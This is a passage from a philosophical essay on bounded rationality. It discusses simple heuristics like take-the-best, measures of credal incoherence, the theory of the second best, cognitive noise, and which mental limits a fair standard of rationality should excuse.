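Czerlinski, Gigerenzer and Goldstein tested the claim in 1999 on 20 data sets, on topics ranging from school dropout rates to house prices. They fitted each method to half of the cases and then applied it to pairs from the other half. The main rival was multiple regression, the standard statistical method for finding the best weight for each cue. They also tested tallying, which counts the cues in favour of each option, weighting them all equally.

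| Method | Cues used, on average | Correct on the cases it learned from | Correct on new cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regression | 7.7 | 77% | 68% |
| Tallying | 7.7 | 73% | 69% |
| Take-the-best | 2.4 | 75% | 71% |

Regression was the most accurate method on the cases used to fit it and the least accurate on new ones, as we would expect of a method that fits chance features of its sample as if they were real patterns. Take-the-best led by only three percentage points on the new cases, but it used less than a third of the cues.

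Regression is a weak benchmark when samples are small. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that the early contests left out standard machine-learning methods, and that Chater, Oaksford and colleagues found in 2003 that these did just as well as take-the-best. In 2006 Schmitt and Martignon described a way of ordering the cues that provably beats the one take-the-best uses. Parpart, Jones and Love showed in 2018 that tallying and take-the-best are extreme cases of a Bayesian method that can give cues any weight between full and none, and that settings between the extremes predicted best. The contests therefore give good evidence that simple rules can match complicated ones when data are scarce, but they don't show that ignoring information is better than using it well.

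The count of 2.4 cues also makes take-the-best seem a more realistic account of what people do than it is, because it leaves out the work of calculating every cue's validity and putting the cues in order before the first comparison. In the contests, the computer did this work. A person would have to do it from experience, and Gluck and Bower's experiment with the two diseases showed that people do not always manage to.

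### The all-seeing eye

Felin, Koenderink and Krueger (2016), in *Rationality, perception, and the all-seeing eye*, doubt that anyone can say what the best option is, whereas Simon and Gigerenzer doubt that people can find it. They argue that to show someone fell short of the best option, a scientist has to claim a complete and true view of that person's situation. Felin, Koenderink and Krueger call this the assumption of an all-seeing eye, and they find it in Simon's work as well as in Kahneman's.

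In 1956 Simon imagined an animal that looked for food on a surface but could see only a small circle around itself. It settled for food within reach that was good enough. Felin and colleagues object that Simon treats the animal's eye like a camera with a short range. He limits how much it sees but assumes that it sees whatever is there, while the scientist sees the whole surface. They say real perception depends on the kind of animal and on what it is looking for. Many species of frog, for example, don't recognise a fly right in front of them unless it moves.

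Felin and colleagues' best-known example involving people is an experiment by Simons and Chabris, whose subjects counted passes in a film of a basketball game. Many failed to notice a person in a gorilla suit who walked through the scene. Psychologists often cite this as a case of blindness to the obvious. Felin and colleagues reply that the gorilla is obvious only to someone looking for it. The film also contains hair colours, glances between the players and many other things that nobody asked about, and missing those is not a failure.

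The psychologist David Funder replied in the 2017 debate that a detached observer could watch for both the passes and the gorilla, and that Felin and colleagues could not have described the scene otherwise. He feared that denying there is a true account of the scene would mean accepting "alternative facts". Felin and colleagues answered that they do not deny this, but that many statements about a scene are true and which ones matter depends on the question. They recalled that Karl Popper once told a lecture audience simply to observe, expecting them to want to ask what to observe.

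I think this answer mostly succeeds in defending the full-information standard. The coffee shopper wants to know which pack costs less per gram, and an economist can work that out from two prices and two weights without seeing everything else in the shop. The objection is much stronger when the researcher supplies the question afterwards, as in the gorilla experiment, where the people who missed the gorilla had done what the experimenters asked.

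Nick Chater and Mike Oaksford defend the ideal agent in another way. They say economists mostly test whether a person's beliefs and preferences are consistent, which requires no knowledge of the world. Someone who thinks "A and B" is more likely than A alone has contradicted herself, whatever A and B are. This is right, but it defends only the demand for consistency, and a consistent person can still misjudge every prize she is offered.

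Keith Stanovich, a psychologist who studies individual differences in reasoning, thinks that theories of perception are beside the point, because Kahneman used illusions as illustrations and the experiments on judgement do not depend on them. Stanovich adds that people who break the rules of rational choice usually endorse those rules afterwards, and often agree that two wordings of a problem are the same. In the same debate, however, Barry Schwartz cites a study in which Deborah Frisch showed people pairs of problems that they had answered differently. For virtually every pair, most of them insisted that the two versions were not the same. Nielsen and Rehbeck's results suggest that both men are partly right, since people readily corrected some violations and left many others uncorrected.

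Felin and colleagues' main objection to Gigerenzer is that he doesn't explain where the cues come from. Under take-the-best, a person tries the most valid cue first, but this doesn't explain why she thought of football teams at all, out of everything she knows about Dortmund. Nordli and colleagues answer that natural selection has tuned animals to the cues that matter for survival. That seems a fair answer for the ant, but football is far too recent for natural selection to have tuned people to it. Ecological rationality is therefore left as a theory of what to do with cues once a person has them.

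### Success by what measure?

When Czerlinski and colleagues scored take-the-best, they looked up the right answers. A choice counted as a success if it matched the true features of the options, which is the full-information standard, applied to a rule's average instead of a single choice. In the notation used earlier, a rule $a(r)$ for acting on what a person perceives earns

$$E[u(a(r),x)],$$

and the number of cues it needs is a rough measure of the cost $K$. Anyone who picks the rule with the best balance of the two is applying the given-capacity standard. She has stopped optimising over cities and started optimising over rules.

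Simon anticipated this in 1955, when he wrote that to decide whether one procedure is more rational than another, we usually have to construct a "broader criterion of rationality" that covers both. The house seller in his example can satisfice with any minimum price he likes, but the paper's appendix uses ordinary optimisation to find the best minimum. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy makes a similar point about consistency. Gigerenzer has argued against treating consistency as a test of rationality, but the take-the-best heuristic works only if the person can rank her cues, and a ranking has to be transitive.

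Counting right answers is also not always a good way to judge a decision rule. The encyclopedia's example is credit card fraud. Suppose 30 of 1,000 payments are fraudulent. A bank that approves everything is right 97% of the time. A second bank catches 27 of the frauds but also blocks 53 honest payments, so it is right only 94.4% of the time. If a missed fraud costs €200 and a wrongly blocked payment costs €5, the first bank loses €6,000 and the second €865. To see that the second bank's rule is better, we have to give each outcome a utility and weight it by how often it happens.

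A rule's success also has to be measured against the person's own goals. Stanovich argues that evolution shaped many of our quick responses to spread our genes, which is not the same as getting us what we want. A rule's past success is also weak evidence that it will keep working when other people can change the environment and profit from its failure. A shopper who has learned that large packs are better value does well to buy them until the shop notices and raises their price. Stanovich mentions the extended warranty on a $150 device, which sellers offer because they know how customers respond.

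A defender of Simon can accept much of this and still resist the conclusion. Comparing two rules requires a measure of success, but it doesn't require that a best rule exist or that anyone could find it. People can satisfice among rules as they do among offers for a house. The measure may also be impossible to apply in advance. $E[u(a(r),x)]$ is an average over an environment, and in a new environment nobody knows what to average over. If the house is the first for sale in a new town, an economist can't tell the owner what minimum to set. Even after the sale, she will have seen only the offers that came before it, so she still won't know whether he should have waited.

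## The view that the ideal is a standard to approximate

Simon wanted a theory of rationality whose standards people can meet. Many philosophers reply that a standard can be correct even if nobody meets it. A pianist who plays a wrong note has made a mistake, even if no one alive could play the piece without one. On this view, the ideal agent defines perfect rationality, and the useful question about real people is how far they fall short of it, as everyone does.

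### A remote digit of π

Savage's 1967 example of a bet on π shows why falling short of the ideal can be sensible. Suppose someone offers a woman €10 for naming a digit of π so remote that finding it would take €50 of computer time. A guess has a one in ten chance of being right, so it is worth €1. Computing the digit would raise her expected winnings by €9 but cost her €50, so she should guess.

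But the digit follows from the definition of π, which she knows. The theory assumes that she knows everything that follows from what she knows, which philosophers call logical omniscience, so it requires her to give the right digit a probability of 1 and the other nine a probability of 0. Giving each digit a probability of 1/10 breaks the theory's rules, although it seems the only reasonable thing to do. Savage himself wrote that "some departures from theory are inevitable, and some even laudable".

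The philosopher Ian Hacking replied that the problem concerns logical consequences of every kind, including the coffee shopper's price per gram.

There are two reasons to expect the paradox that Savage feared. Deciding whether to think also takes thought, and the usual rules of probability don't allow doubt about a mathematical truth, so a theory that permits such doubt needs other rules. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a way around the second problem by the statistician I. J. Good, who imagined an accomplice who knows the digit but won't reveal it. The woman can coherently be unsure what the accomplice would say, because logic doesn't determine that. The encyclopedia objects that this changes the question, and it does seem to, since she is betting on π and not on the accomplice.

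Other theorists have kept logical omniscience as the standard and tried to measure how badly people miss it.

### Degrees of incoherence

A credence is a degree of belief, from 0 for certainly false to 1 for certainly true. A person's credences are coherent if they obey the axioms of probability. If someone has a credence of 0.6 that it will rain tomorrow and 0.6 that it won't, her credences are incoherent, because the two should add up to 1. She thinks 60 cents is a fair price for a ticket that pays €1 if it rains, and also for one that pays €1 if it doesn't. A trader sells her both for €1.20. Exactly one ticket pays, so she loses 20 cents whether or not it rains. Philosophers call a set of bets that guarantees a loss a Dutch book.

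The loss alone is a poor measure of her incoherence, because the trader could sell her ten of each ticket and take €2 from her without any change in her beliefs. Schervish, Seidenfeld and Kadane therefore divided the sure loss by the total stakes. For a credence of $p$ in a claim and $q$ in its negation, with a €1 ticket on each, this gives

$$\frac{|p+q-1|}{2}.$$

Her score is 0.2/2 = 0.1. In *Degrees of Incoherence, Dutch Bookability & Guidance Value*, Konek applies the same method to a man with a credence of 0.2 in heads and 0.2 in tails. This time the trader buys the pair of tickets for 40 cents and collects €1, so the man loses 60 cents and scores 0.3.

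The measure doesn't rise when a person makes the same mistake about more things. Suppose the woman also has credences of 0.6 that the home side will win a football match and 0.6 that it won't. The trader can now take 40 cents from her, but the stakes also double to €4, so her score is still 0.1. In *Measuring the overall incoherence of credence functions*, Staffel (2015) looks for a measure that covers all of a person's credences together. Dividing by the largest single stake would do this, giving 0.2 for the rain alone and 0.4 for the rain and the match. Each score is also a distance, the total amount by which she has to change her credences to become coherent. For the rain alone, she could lower each credence to 0.5, a total change of 0.2. Staffel argues that one measure based on Dutch books, with a corresponding measure of distance, captures overall incoherence best.

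We can also grade people by their distance from other parts of the ideal. Daoust's *What Second-Best Epistemology Could Be* (2024) compares two people who know that the chance of an event is 0.5. One has a credence of 0.49 in the event and the other 0.1. Both break the rule that a credence should match a known chance, but the second breaks it far more badly, with a squared error of 0.16 against the first's 0.0001.

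The scores can be misleading about how sensible people are, as the bet on π shows under Schervish, Seidenfeld and Kadane's measure. The woman who gives each digit a probability of 1/10 would sell a €1 ticket on any of them for 10 cents, so someone who has computed the digit can buy the ticket on it and be certain to gain 90 cents. The woman's score is therefore 0.9, nine times that of the person confused about the rain. Yet that person could correct her mistake in a few seconds, whereas the woman betting on π would have to spend €50 to correct hers.

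### What closeness is good for

If nobody can be perfectly coherent, people need a reason to become more coherent than they are. Staffel's answer, as Konek describes it, is that the benefits arrive gradually. The table shows what happens if the woman lowers both her credences about the rain. The error is the sum of the squared gaps between her credences and the truth, counting a true claim as 1 and a false one as 0:

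| Credence in rain and in no rain | Sure loss on two €1 tickets | Error, whether or not it rains |
|---|---|---|
| 0.60 each | 20 cents | 0.520 |
| 0.55 each | 10 cents | 0.505 |
| 0.50 each | 0 | 0.500 |

Each step makes her harder to exploit and more accurate, whatever the weather turns out to be. The gain in accuracy is small, but she gets it without learning anything about the weather.

Konek accepts the argument about accuracy but doubts that a smaller sure loss means better decisions. A conspiracy theorist can be perfectly coherent, and nobody should take his advice. Konek's main example is the man with a credence of 0.2 in heads and 0.2 in tails, who also knows that the coin lands heads 20% of the time. The nearest coherent credences are 0.5 and 0.5. Suppose he moves to them and then has to choose between two bets:

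| | Heads | Tails | Real expected value | Value if heads and tails seem equally likely |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First bet | 3 | 4 | 3.8 | 3.5 |
| Second bet | −1 | 6 | 4.6 | 2.5 |

He will now choose the first bet, which is worse. Before he became coherent, he would have chosen the second bet whenever he reasoned from his correct credence in heads. He should have kept that credence and raised his credence in tails to 0.8.

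This is less damaging to Staffel than it may seem. She suggests moving to the nearest coherent credences when a person has nothing else to go on, but this man knew the chances. She also says her theory evaluates credences and "cannot (and is not intended to)" settle how a particular person should revise them. Konek wants to keep her general strategy but replace the sure loss with a measure of how well credences guide choices over many possible bets. He shows that if this measure is similar enough to the measure of accuracy, some way of approaching coherence is sure to improve credences on both.

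### The second-best problem

The man with the coin could have reached the right credences, but approximation is more troublesome when a person cannot meet one of the requirements at all. In 1956 the economists Richard Lipsey and Kelvin Lancaster showed that if one condition for the best outcome cannot be met, meeting the others may no longer be the best policy. Economists call this the theory of the second best.

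The woman who judges second-hand lamps by eye illustrates it. As before, the lamps are worth €20 on average and cost €27 each. An ideal agent with her eyesight would meet two requirements. She would correct her impression towards the average value, and she would buy a lamp exactly when she thought it was worth more than its price. But suppose our buyer can't make the correction. When a lamp looks like a €30 lamp, she believes it is worth €30, however much experience she has.

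If she still meets the second requirement, she will buy about 161 of every 1,000 lamps she sees and lose about €260 on them. If she breaks that requirement too, and refuses any lamp that seems worth less than €34, she will buy only about 24 and gain about €32. This looks irrational, because she would be turning down lamps she believes to be worth up to €7 more than their price, but it would leave her better off.

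Whether this counts against approximating the ideal depends on what "approximating" means. Daoust distinguishes several meanings, including sharing as many features as possible with the ideal and getting as much of its value as possible. By refusing lamps that seem worth less than €34, the buyer meets fewer of the ideal agent's requirements but makes the same purchases. Trying to get as much of the value as possible is hard to object to, but she can't work out from that aim that €34 is the right limit. Copying the ideal agent's features would be much easier advice to follow, but it would lose her money.

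Daoust thinks the view that we should copy the ideal's features is too easy to refute. A host's ideal party has 100 guests and cake for 100, but if nobody comes, she shouldn't bake cake for 100. A more careful host would preserve the relation of one slice per guest, and so bake nothing. The theory of the second best is interesting because preserving even a relation like this can be harmful. Daoust constructs a case in which, because of a constraint on her credences, a person can get as close as possible to coherence only by breaking a relation that would hold at the ideal. However, the constraint is an equation he chose for the purpose, and he concedes that ordinary mental limits, such as how many inferences a person can make, are hard to represent this way. His case therefore proves that the problem is possible, but not how often it affects people who are short of time or memory.

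The theory also indicates that copying the ideal is safe unless the value of meeting one requirement depends on whether the person meets another. In one of Daoust's examples, driving and drinking each make a man happy, but doing both at once leaves him worse off. The lamp buyer's two requirements interact in this way, since how much she gains by acting on an estimate depends on how good the estimate is. If one of them had instead been to count her change correctly, meeting it would have helped her however badly she judged lamps.

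The same issue comes up when people disagree. Suppose two equally careful people add up the same column of figures and get different totals. Someone who never makes mistakes has no reason to reconsider, but anyone else would be foolish not to check. The philosopher Joshua DiPaolo argues that fallible people need secondary norms, which compensate for their fallibility and can conflict with the norms for a perfect reasoner. On this account, there is a primary sense in which you should believe what your evidence supports and a secondary sense in which you should not. The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz is inclined to agree that people should allow for their own fallibility when they disagree, but he complains that DiPaolo has shown only that we can say this if we want to, and has given no argument to convince someone who doesn't.

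### Ideal norms and norms for limited people

If people need norms of their own, the ideal norms may serve no purpose. Christopher Cherniak argued in *Minimal Rationality* (1986) that to count as rational, a person needs to make only some of the inferences open to her. No one could make all of them. To check by brute force whether a set of beliefs about 100 unrelated matters is consistent, someone might have to go through $2^{100}$ combinations of true and false. At a billion combinations a second, this would take about 40 trillion years. Faster methods exist, but nobody has found one that is fast in every case.

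In *Putting Logic in Its Place* (2004), David Christensen defended coherence as an ideal that can make some beliefs better than others even though nobody attains it. Carr (2022) develops this position in *Why Ideal Epistemology?* and compares it to a library's rules. Kerry ought to return her books by 6 p.m. But it is 5:40 and she is an hour away, so she ought to return them tomorrow and pay the fine. Both statements are true, and they rely on the same ranking of better and worse behaviour. They differ only in whether they treat her lateness as settled. Similarly, Carr thinks that a person ought never to forget evidence, and that if she has forgotten some, her credences ought to fit what she remembers. On this view, ideal norms are the special case in which we don't treat any mental limits as settled.

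Carr goes further and argues that only the ideal norms are independent of convention and context. We usually excuse people for having limited memory and slow minds, but not for wishful thinking or for overrating their own driving. Carr finds no principled difference between the two kinds of failing. Overconfidence may be as universal as forgetfulness, and people can improve their memories with practice, just as they can learn to be less biased.

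Everyday standards can even be stricter than ideal ones. Carr imagines a man who moves in one step from the axioms of arithmetic to the theorem that every whole number is the sum of four squares (7, for example, is 4 + 1 + 1 + 1). The inference is valid, so an ideal agent could make it, but most of us would call it a lucky guess. Carr argues that people criticise each other's reasoning to know whom to trust, which requires a short, shared list of approved steps. Many different lists would work equally well.

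Thorstad replies, in *Why bounded rationality (in epistemology)?*, that nobody thinks a person ought to lift a five-ton boulder, or walk from Oxford to London merely because she can. He sees no reason to treat thinking differently, and he leans towards the view that there is only one kind of rationality, which takes our limits into account. He denies that this makes rationality a matter of convention. For instance, we could say that people should reason in whatever way makes their own beliefs most accurate, given their abilities, and this standard would not depend on agreement with anyone else.

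Thorstad also offers a way to draw the line that Carr thinks nobody can draw. Cognitive scientists distinguish a mind's architecture, which stays constant over time and across tasks, from the beliefs and methods it happens to contain. Working memory capacity is part of the architecture, but a habit of wishful thinking is not. Thorstad proposes that we excuse only architectural limits, because those are the ones a person can't change at the moment of choice.

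This is a good answer to the charge that the line is arbitrary, and it sorts most of Carr's examples correctly. Cognitive noise is harder to place. It seems to be part of how the mind represents quantities, but Dewan and Neligh's subjects counted dots much more accurately when the rewards were higher, so some of their imprecision was not fixed.

Although neither Thorstad nor Carr claims that the norms they consider less fundamental are useless, they disagree about whether ideal norms or norms for limited people are fundamental. *Robustness and the Distinctive Properties of Epistemic Ideals* (2026) challenges Carr on this point, arguing that anyone who wants robust norms has to check whether results about idealised reasoners still hold for other reasoners. The lamp buyer's case is a small example of a result that doesn't. Buying whenever a lamp seems worth more than its price is a perfect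 rule for someone with the best possible estimates, but an expensive one for her.

### Judging the choice and judging the chooser

Much of the quarrel is easier to settle if we separate evaluating an answer from advising or blaming the person who gave it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates this with arithmetic. The same axioms determine the right answer to a sum for a child and for an adult, but a good teacher will teach them differently, and would not recite the axioms to either. A child and an accountant who both say that 7 × 8 is 54 are wrong by the same standard, but we would blame only the accountant.

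The separation also helps with what Thorstad (2022), in *Two Paradoxes of Bounded Rationality*, calls the problem of rational irrationality, where a person deliberates as well as she reasonably can but makes a choice that seems irrational. This sounds contradictory only if one verdict has to cover both the deliberation and the choice. Thorstad allows that a belief can be faulty even when the person formed it by a fully rational process and avoiding the fault would have wasted her time.

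Misperception often produces this combination. When the lamp buyer makes the proper correction and so passes up a bargain, her choice is an error by the full-information standard, but she has no reason to reproach herself. Conversely, a buyer who never thinks about what lamps are usually worth may pick up a bargain by luck, and we could still reasonably tell her to be more careful.

It is less clear how to describe the student in Khaw and colleagues' experiment who takes a certain $22.20 over a bet that is worth more on average. Their model does not require her to know the numbers, but it still treats her as an ideal reasoner about her rough impressions of them. A philosopher could instead say that she knew the numbers, since she could have repeated them, but, like the woman betting on π, failed to draw the conclusion that follows from them.

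The philosopher would call the student's beliefs incoherent, while the economists would not. But how much we should blame her is the same under either description, because it depends on how hard it would have been for her to do better. The woman betting on π would have needed €50 of computer time to do better. The student needed only one multiplication, though it would have earned her just a few dollars on average.

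## Which limits a fair standard should allow for

We excuse people for failing to do what they couldn't reasonably have done, so a fair standard should allow for how hard it would have been to do better. But some limit lies behind every poor choice, so nobody would ever make an error if we excused every limit. Yet almost everybody falls short of a standard that allows for none. In a 1969 passage quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Tversky doubted that anyone could reach firm conclusions about human rationality without analyzing in detail the time and effort people need to evaluate their options.

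Rahnev and Denison (2018), in *Suboptimality in perceptual decision making*, reviewed the evidence on simple perceptual judgements, such as whether a pattern is drifting left or right. They use a formula that separates the places where a judgement can go wrong. A person with an impression $r$ should choose the option $a$ that minimises

$$\sum_x p(r\mid x)\,p(x)\,L(a,x).$$

Here $p(r\mid x)$ is the chance that she would get the impression $r$ if the true state were $x$, her prior $p(x)$ is how likely she thought $x$ was before she looked, and $L(a,x)$ is what she loses by choosing $a$ when $x$ is true. She can go wrong because her impression is noisy, because her prior is mistaken, because she counts costs that the experimenter doesn't, or because she fails to pick the best option given her impression, prior and costs.

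Rahnev and Denison point out that if we judged a person only on how well she chooses given the information she has, she would count as optimal even if she shut her eyes and guessed at random. So a fair standard also has to cover some of what comes before the choice. An obvious compromise is to hold people responsible for whatever they can control, but it is often hard to find out what that is.

### Noise in the senses and in thought

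Sensory noise is the easiest limit to excuse. The number of photons that reach the eye from a dim light varies at random, and effort cannot reduce this variation. However, early models of vision that allowed only for limits in the light and the eye predicted that people would see much better than they do, so much of the imprecision must arise later, in the brain.

Sanborn, Zhu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Noise in Cognition* that most of the noise in people's behaviour arises in thought. They distinguish sensory noise, response noise (such as pressing the wrong key) and computational noise, which enters while a person works out an answer. They cite a study by Drugowitsch and colleagues in which people saw a series of tilted patterns and judged which category the series came from. Sensory noise distorts the evidence for every category at once, response noise enters only at the end, and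 computational noise builds up with each new pattern. Drugowitsch and colleagues could therefore tell the three apart by varying the number of patterns and categories. They also repeated identical series to separate random errors from a consistently wrong method. Random errors in computation accounted for two thirds of the noise in people's behaviour.

People also choose inconsistently between written gambles, where they can read every number clearly. When two gambles have similar expected values, people reverse about 25% of their choices when they see the same pair again. Some people become more cautious as the experiment goes on, but more than 14% of repeated choices remain inconsistent after researchers allow for this. People are much more consistent when one gamble is plainly better, such as when one offers a 15% chance of £30 and a 10% chance of £10, and the other offers a 10% chance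 of £30 and a 15% chance of £10. In two studies of such pairs, people were inconsistent only 2% and 5% of the time. Much of the randomness therefore seems to come from weighing chances against prizes, which people don't need to do when one gamble is plainly better.

Sanborn and colleagues also suggest that the noise is useful. The brain can't work out the probability of every possible explanation of what it sees, so it may move at random between explanations and visit the likelier ones more often. Suppose an animal in the grass is 80% likely to be a cheetah and 20% likely to be a leopard. Someone thinking "leopard" always moves to "cheetah", but moves back only one time in four (0.2/0.8). In the long run she will spend 80% of her time on "cheetah", although she only needs to know how much likelier one animal is than the other. If she answers after a few steps, her answer will be partly random.

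The evidence for this comes from people's errors. When people tried to tap a key every three seconds, 1,000 times in a row, their errors drifted slowly and sometimes jumped, as they would if each guess started from the last one. This shows that random exploration is a plausible source of the noise, but not that the noise does people any good, since a badly designed brain might also drift and jump.

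If people do sample in this way, computational noise is not a fixed limit, because they can take more samples before they answer. With independent samples, four times as many would halve the typical random error. But samples that resemble their neighbours are worth less. If the correlation between neighbours is $\rho$ and fades steadily with distance, a large number $n$ of samples is worth only about

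$$n\,\frac{1-\rho}{1+\rho}$$

independent ones. With $\rho=0.8$, 36 samples are worth four. More thought would still help, but slowly.

Noise that arises in thought may still be beyond a person's control, as the size of her working memory is. But there is some evidence that it falls when she tries harder or has more attention to spare. Dewan and Neligh's subjects counted dots better for higher rewards, and Sanborn and colleagues cite a finding that people choose between gambles less predictably when they have something else on their minds. A fair standard should therefore excuse the noise that remains after a reasonable effort, which may be much less than the noise in a quick choice.

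### Attention and haste

The economist John Conlisk once walked into a post while watching a bird. His family called it a dumb move. In *Why Bounded Rationality?* (1996), he jokes that he could have told economists that watching the bird was worth the small risk of a collision. That excuse is good only if posts are rare and the bird was worth watching.

Thorstad describes a more serious case, in which a mother preoccupied with her job, paying for food and educating her children takes out a loan she can't repay, and the family loses its home. He thinks she divided her attention rationally but still made an irrational choice. If so, scarce attention excuses how she deliberated, but it doesn't make the loan a good decision.

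Haste can be the right policy. Suppose someone has half an hour to answer as many questions as she can, with a point for each correct answer and a pause of 1.5 seconds between questions:

| Time per answer | Accuracy | Questions answered | Points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 seconds | 55% | 1,059 | 582 |
| 0.5 seconds | 70% | 900 | **630** |
| 1 second | 80% | 720 | 576 |
| 2 seconds | 88% | 514 | 453 |

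She should get 30% of the questions wrong. Rahnev and Denison report that in most experiments of this kind, people answer too slowly. They also spend longer on hard questions than on easy ones, although they would earn more by doing the opposite. Perhaps they care about being right as well as about points, in which case the experimenter has overlooked one of their aims.

Airport screeners and doctors looking for tumours miss too many rare targets because they stop looking too soon. Wolfe and colleagues found that people searched for longer and missed fewer targets if they first did a block of trials with many targets and were told how they had done. So we can't excuse the misses as a limit of their eyesight. It is less clear that we should blame them, since they may not have known that they were stopping too soon.

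### Old expectations in new places

A newcomer can be excused for errors that come from a mistaken prior. If the buyer who judges lamps by eye moves to a shop where the average value is €40 instead of €20, she will at first undervalue nearly everything, and she has no way of knowing better. How long this excuse lasts depends on how confident she could reasonably have been that the new shop would resemble the old one.

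Suppose she finds out the true value of each lamp after judging it. If her expectation of a €20 average had a standard deviation of €10, a single lamp worth €40 should raise it to €36. If the standard deviation was only €1, it should take about 100 such lamps to raise it as far. Two buyers with the same experience of the new shop can therefore disagree widely without either having reasoned badly. We can criticise the one who updates more slowly only if she had no good grounds for being so sure.

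Rahnev and Denison consider a similar excuse for people in experiments where one answer is right more often than the other. People usually lean towards the more common answer, but not far enough. Someone who began by assuming that both answers were equally common should lean too little while still learning how common each one is. But people also lean too little when experimenters tell them the exact probabilities before each trial. Slow learning can't explain that, although a distorted sense of probability might.

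Some expectations are harder to unlearn. People tend to repeat their previous answer even when the trials come in random order, perhaps because most things in ordinary life stay the same from one moment to the next. Many visual illusions persist after thousands of trials, and also in people who know about them. We can hardly blame someone for an illusion she can't help seeing, but she may still be able to act on what she knows. For example, moving objects often look slower when they stand out less from their background, and a driver who knows this can check her speedometer in fog.

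The same goes for a rule that suited an earlier environment. Its past success explains why a person has the rule, and excuses her for using it until she has had a fair chance to notice that the environment has changed. But a defender of ecological rationality should agree that past success doesn't make the rule a good one now.

### Deciding how long to think

Most of these excuses depend on how much effort a decision deserved. Working that out also takes effort.

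Conlisk states the difficulty as a sequence of problems. Problem $P$ is to find the best choice. Problem $F(P)$ is to decide how much costly thought to give $P$. Solving $F(P)$ also takes thought, so there is a further problem, $F(F(P))$, of deciding how much thought to give $F(P)$, and so on without end.

Suppose a woman is choosing an electricity tariff and values her time at €25 an hour. If she picks without thinking, she can expect to lose €100 compared with the best tariff, and $T$ hours of comparison would reduce the loss to $100/(1+T)$. She should choose $T$ to minimise

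$$\frac{100}{1+T}+25\,T,$$

which gives one hour and a total cost of €75. To find this out, she would have to know how quickly comparing tariffs reduces her loss, which is the kind of thing Simon thought people usually don't know. *Cognitive Economics* makes the point generally: deciding how long to think about a decision is almost always harder than the decision itself. Conlisk asks why someone who can't solve $P$ should be able to solve $F(P)$.

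His practical advice is to stop at $F(P)$, as economists do, because the later problems seem too convoluted to be worth modelling. That is sensible for a forecaster but arbitrary when judging people. If we stopped there, we would excuse the woman for not finding the best tariff but not for misjudging how long to look.

Lipman (1991), in *How to Decide How to Decide How to*, gives a formal answer. In his example, a person can take either $100 or a prize set by a complicated formula. The prize might be nothing if a certain 500-digit number is prime and $200 otherwise. She can read the formula but doesn't know what prize it gives, so she could also try to compute it before choosing. If she is unsure how to do that, she could buy a book of methods, and if she is unsure which book to buy, she could research that first.

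Lipman starts with a person's basic options and adds every way of resolving her uncertainty about them. He then adds every way of resolving her uncertainty about the new options, and keeps going. He asks whether this ever reaches a fixed point, a set of options to which there is nothing left to add. An ordinary infinite sequence of steps may not be enough. A plan to think about the first level, then the second, and so on for ever would draw on every level, so it would not appear at any of them. Lipman proved that if no single computation reveals too much, we always reach a fixed point by treating the whole infinite sequence as a new starting point and continuing in this way for long enough. The person then takes whichever option in the final set seems best to her.

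The economist builds this sequence, and the person does not have to think through it. Lipman has therefore shown that we can describe someone as choosing optimally, with all the effort of thinking taken into account, without contradiction. This partly answers Savage's worry about paradox.

It doesn't give us a fair standard, though. The proof shows that a suitable set of options exists but not how to find it. Lipman also allows the person's perceptions to be "seriously flawed" and doesn't explain how she formed them. He requires only that she choose what seems best to her, which he thinks we have to assume of everyone. By that test, the woman makes no mistake if she picks a tariff at random because thinking about it seems pointless to her.

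Another reply is that people don't deliberate about how long to think, because evolution or experience has given them habits that work. Habits do stop the regress, since they need no further decision. But Conlisk points out that learning leads to the right amount of thought only under delicate conditions. The person has to face a long series of problems that all deserve the same amount of thought, and she has to settle on that amount in the end. If the woman learns from electricity tariffs to spend an hour on each contract, she will spend too little time on a mortgage. The possible loss is 100 times as large, so she should spend 19 hours on it, and stopping after one would leave her about €4,000 worse off on average.

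Evolution is an even weaker guarantee. Conlisk observes that people who shop wastefully don't die out, but simply live less well.

Thorstad avoids the regress by judging each level separately. We can ask whether the woman chose a good tariff, whether she compared tariffs sensibly, and whether she was right to spend an hour comparing them, and we can answer each question without first answering the next. He adds that people probably face only the first few levels, since nobody can do much about their own twelfth-order deliberation. This seems the best answer for evaluating choices, because an evaluator can work out afterwards that an hour was right even if the woman could not have. But then we are judging how long she thought by information she lacked, which is the full-information standard applied one level up.

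### Can an optimal model fit anything?

The more limits a standard allows for, the easier it is to excuse whatever people do. Conlisk made this complaint about economics in general: "Where the empirical arrow falls, there we paint the utility bullseye." His example is a model by Michael Grossman, which the economist Gary Becker praised for predicting how health varies with economic circumstances. Grossman had noted that versions of the model could account for any correlation between two variables.

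Models of perception have the same weakness. Suppose that a screener's correct decisions cost her nothing. She should then stop a bag if

$$\frac{p(r\mid\text{weapon})}{p(r\mid\text{none})}>\frac{p(\text{none})}{p(\text{weapon})}\times\frac{L(\text{false alarm})}{L(\text{miss})}.$$

Say that she stops a bag only when the image is at least 20 times as likely with a weapon inside as without one. Each row of the table makes this the best possible rule:

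| Share of bags she believes contain a weapon | Cost of a false alarm compared with a miss |
|---|---|
| 1 in 21 | The same |
| 1 in 2 | 20 times as high |
| 1 in 2,001 | One hundredth as high |

We can't tell from her decisions which row is true, because only the product of the two ratios matters. If she misses many weapons, a generous theorist can always find beliefs or costs that justify the misses.

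Rahnev and Denison cite the complete class theorem, by which a theorist who takes the noise and costs as given can find a prior that makes any decision rule optimal, unless another rule would beat it whatever the truth was. A screener who stopped only the safest-looking bags would miss more weapons and raise more false alarms than one who stopped bags at random, so no prior makes her rule optimal. Ben chose each box half the time, although the left one held the prize in 80 cases out of 100. His choices were still optimal if he thought the boxes were equally likely to hold it. They fail Caplin and Martin's test only because it requires his beliefs to match the true frequencies.

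Rahnev and Denison conclude that researchers should stop asking whether perception is optimal, and should instead propose specific priors, cost functions and kinds of noise and test each one in new experiments. They found departures from optimality in every kind of task they reviewed. In one set of their own data, 17 people judged which way a pattern was tilted, and in 57 of 68 sessions they favoured one answer by more than chance would explain. Averaging across people can hide such biases, because one person's preference for left cancels another's for right.

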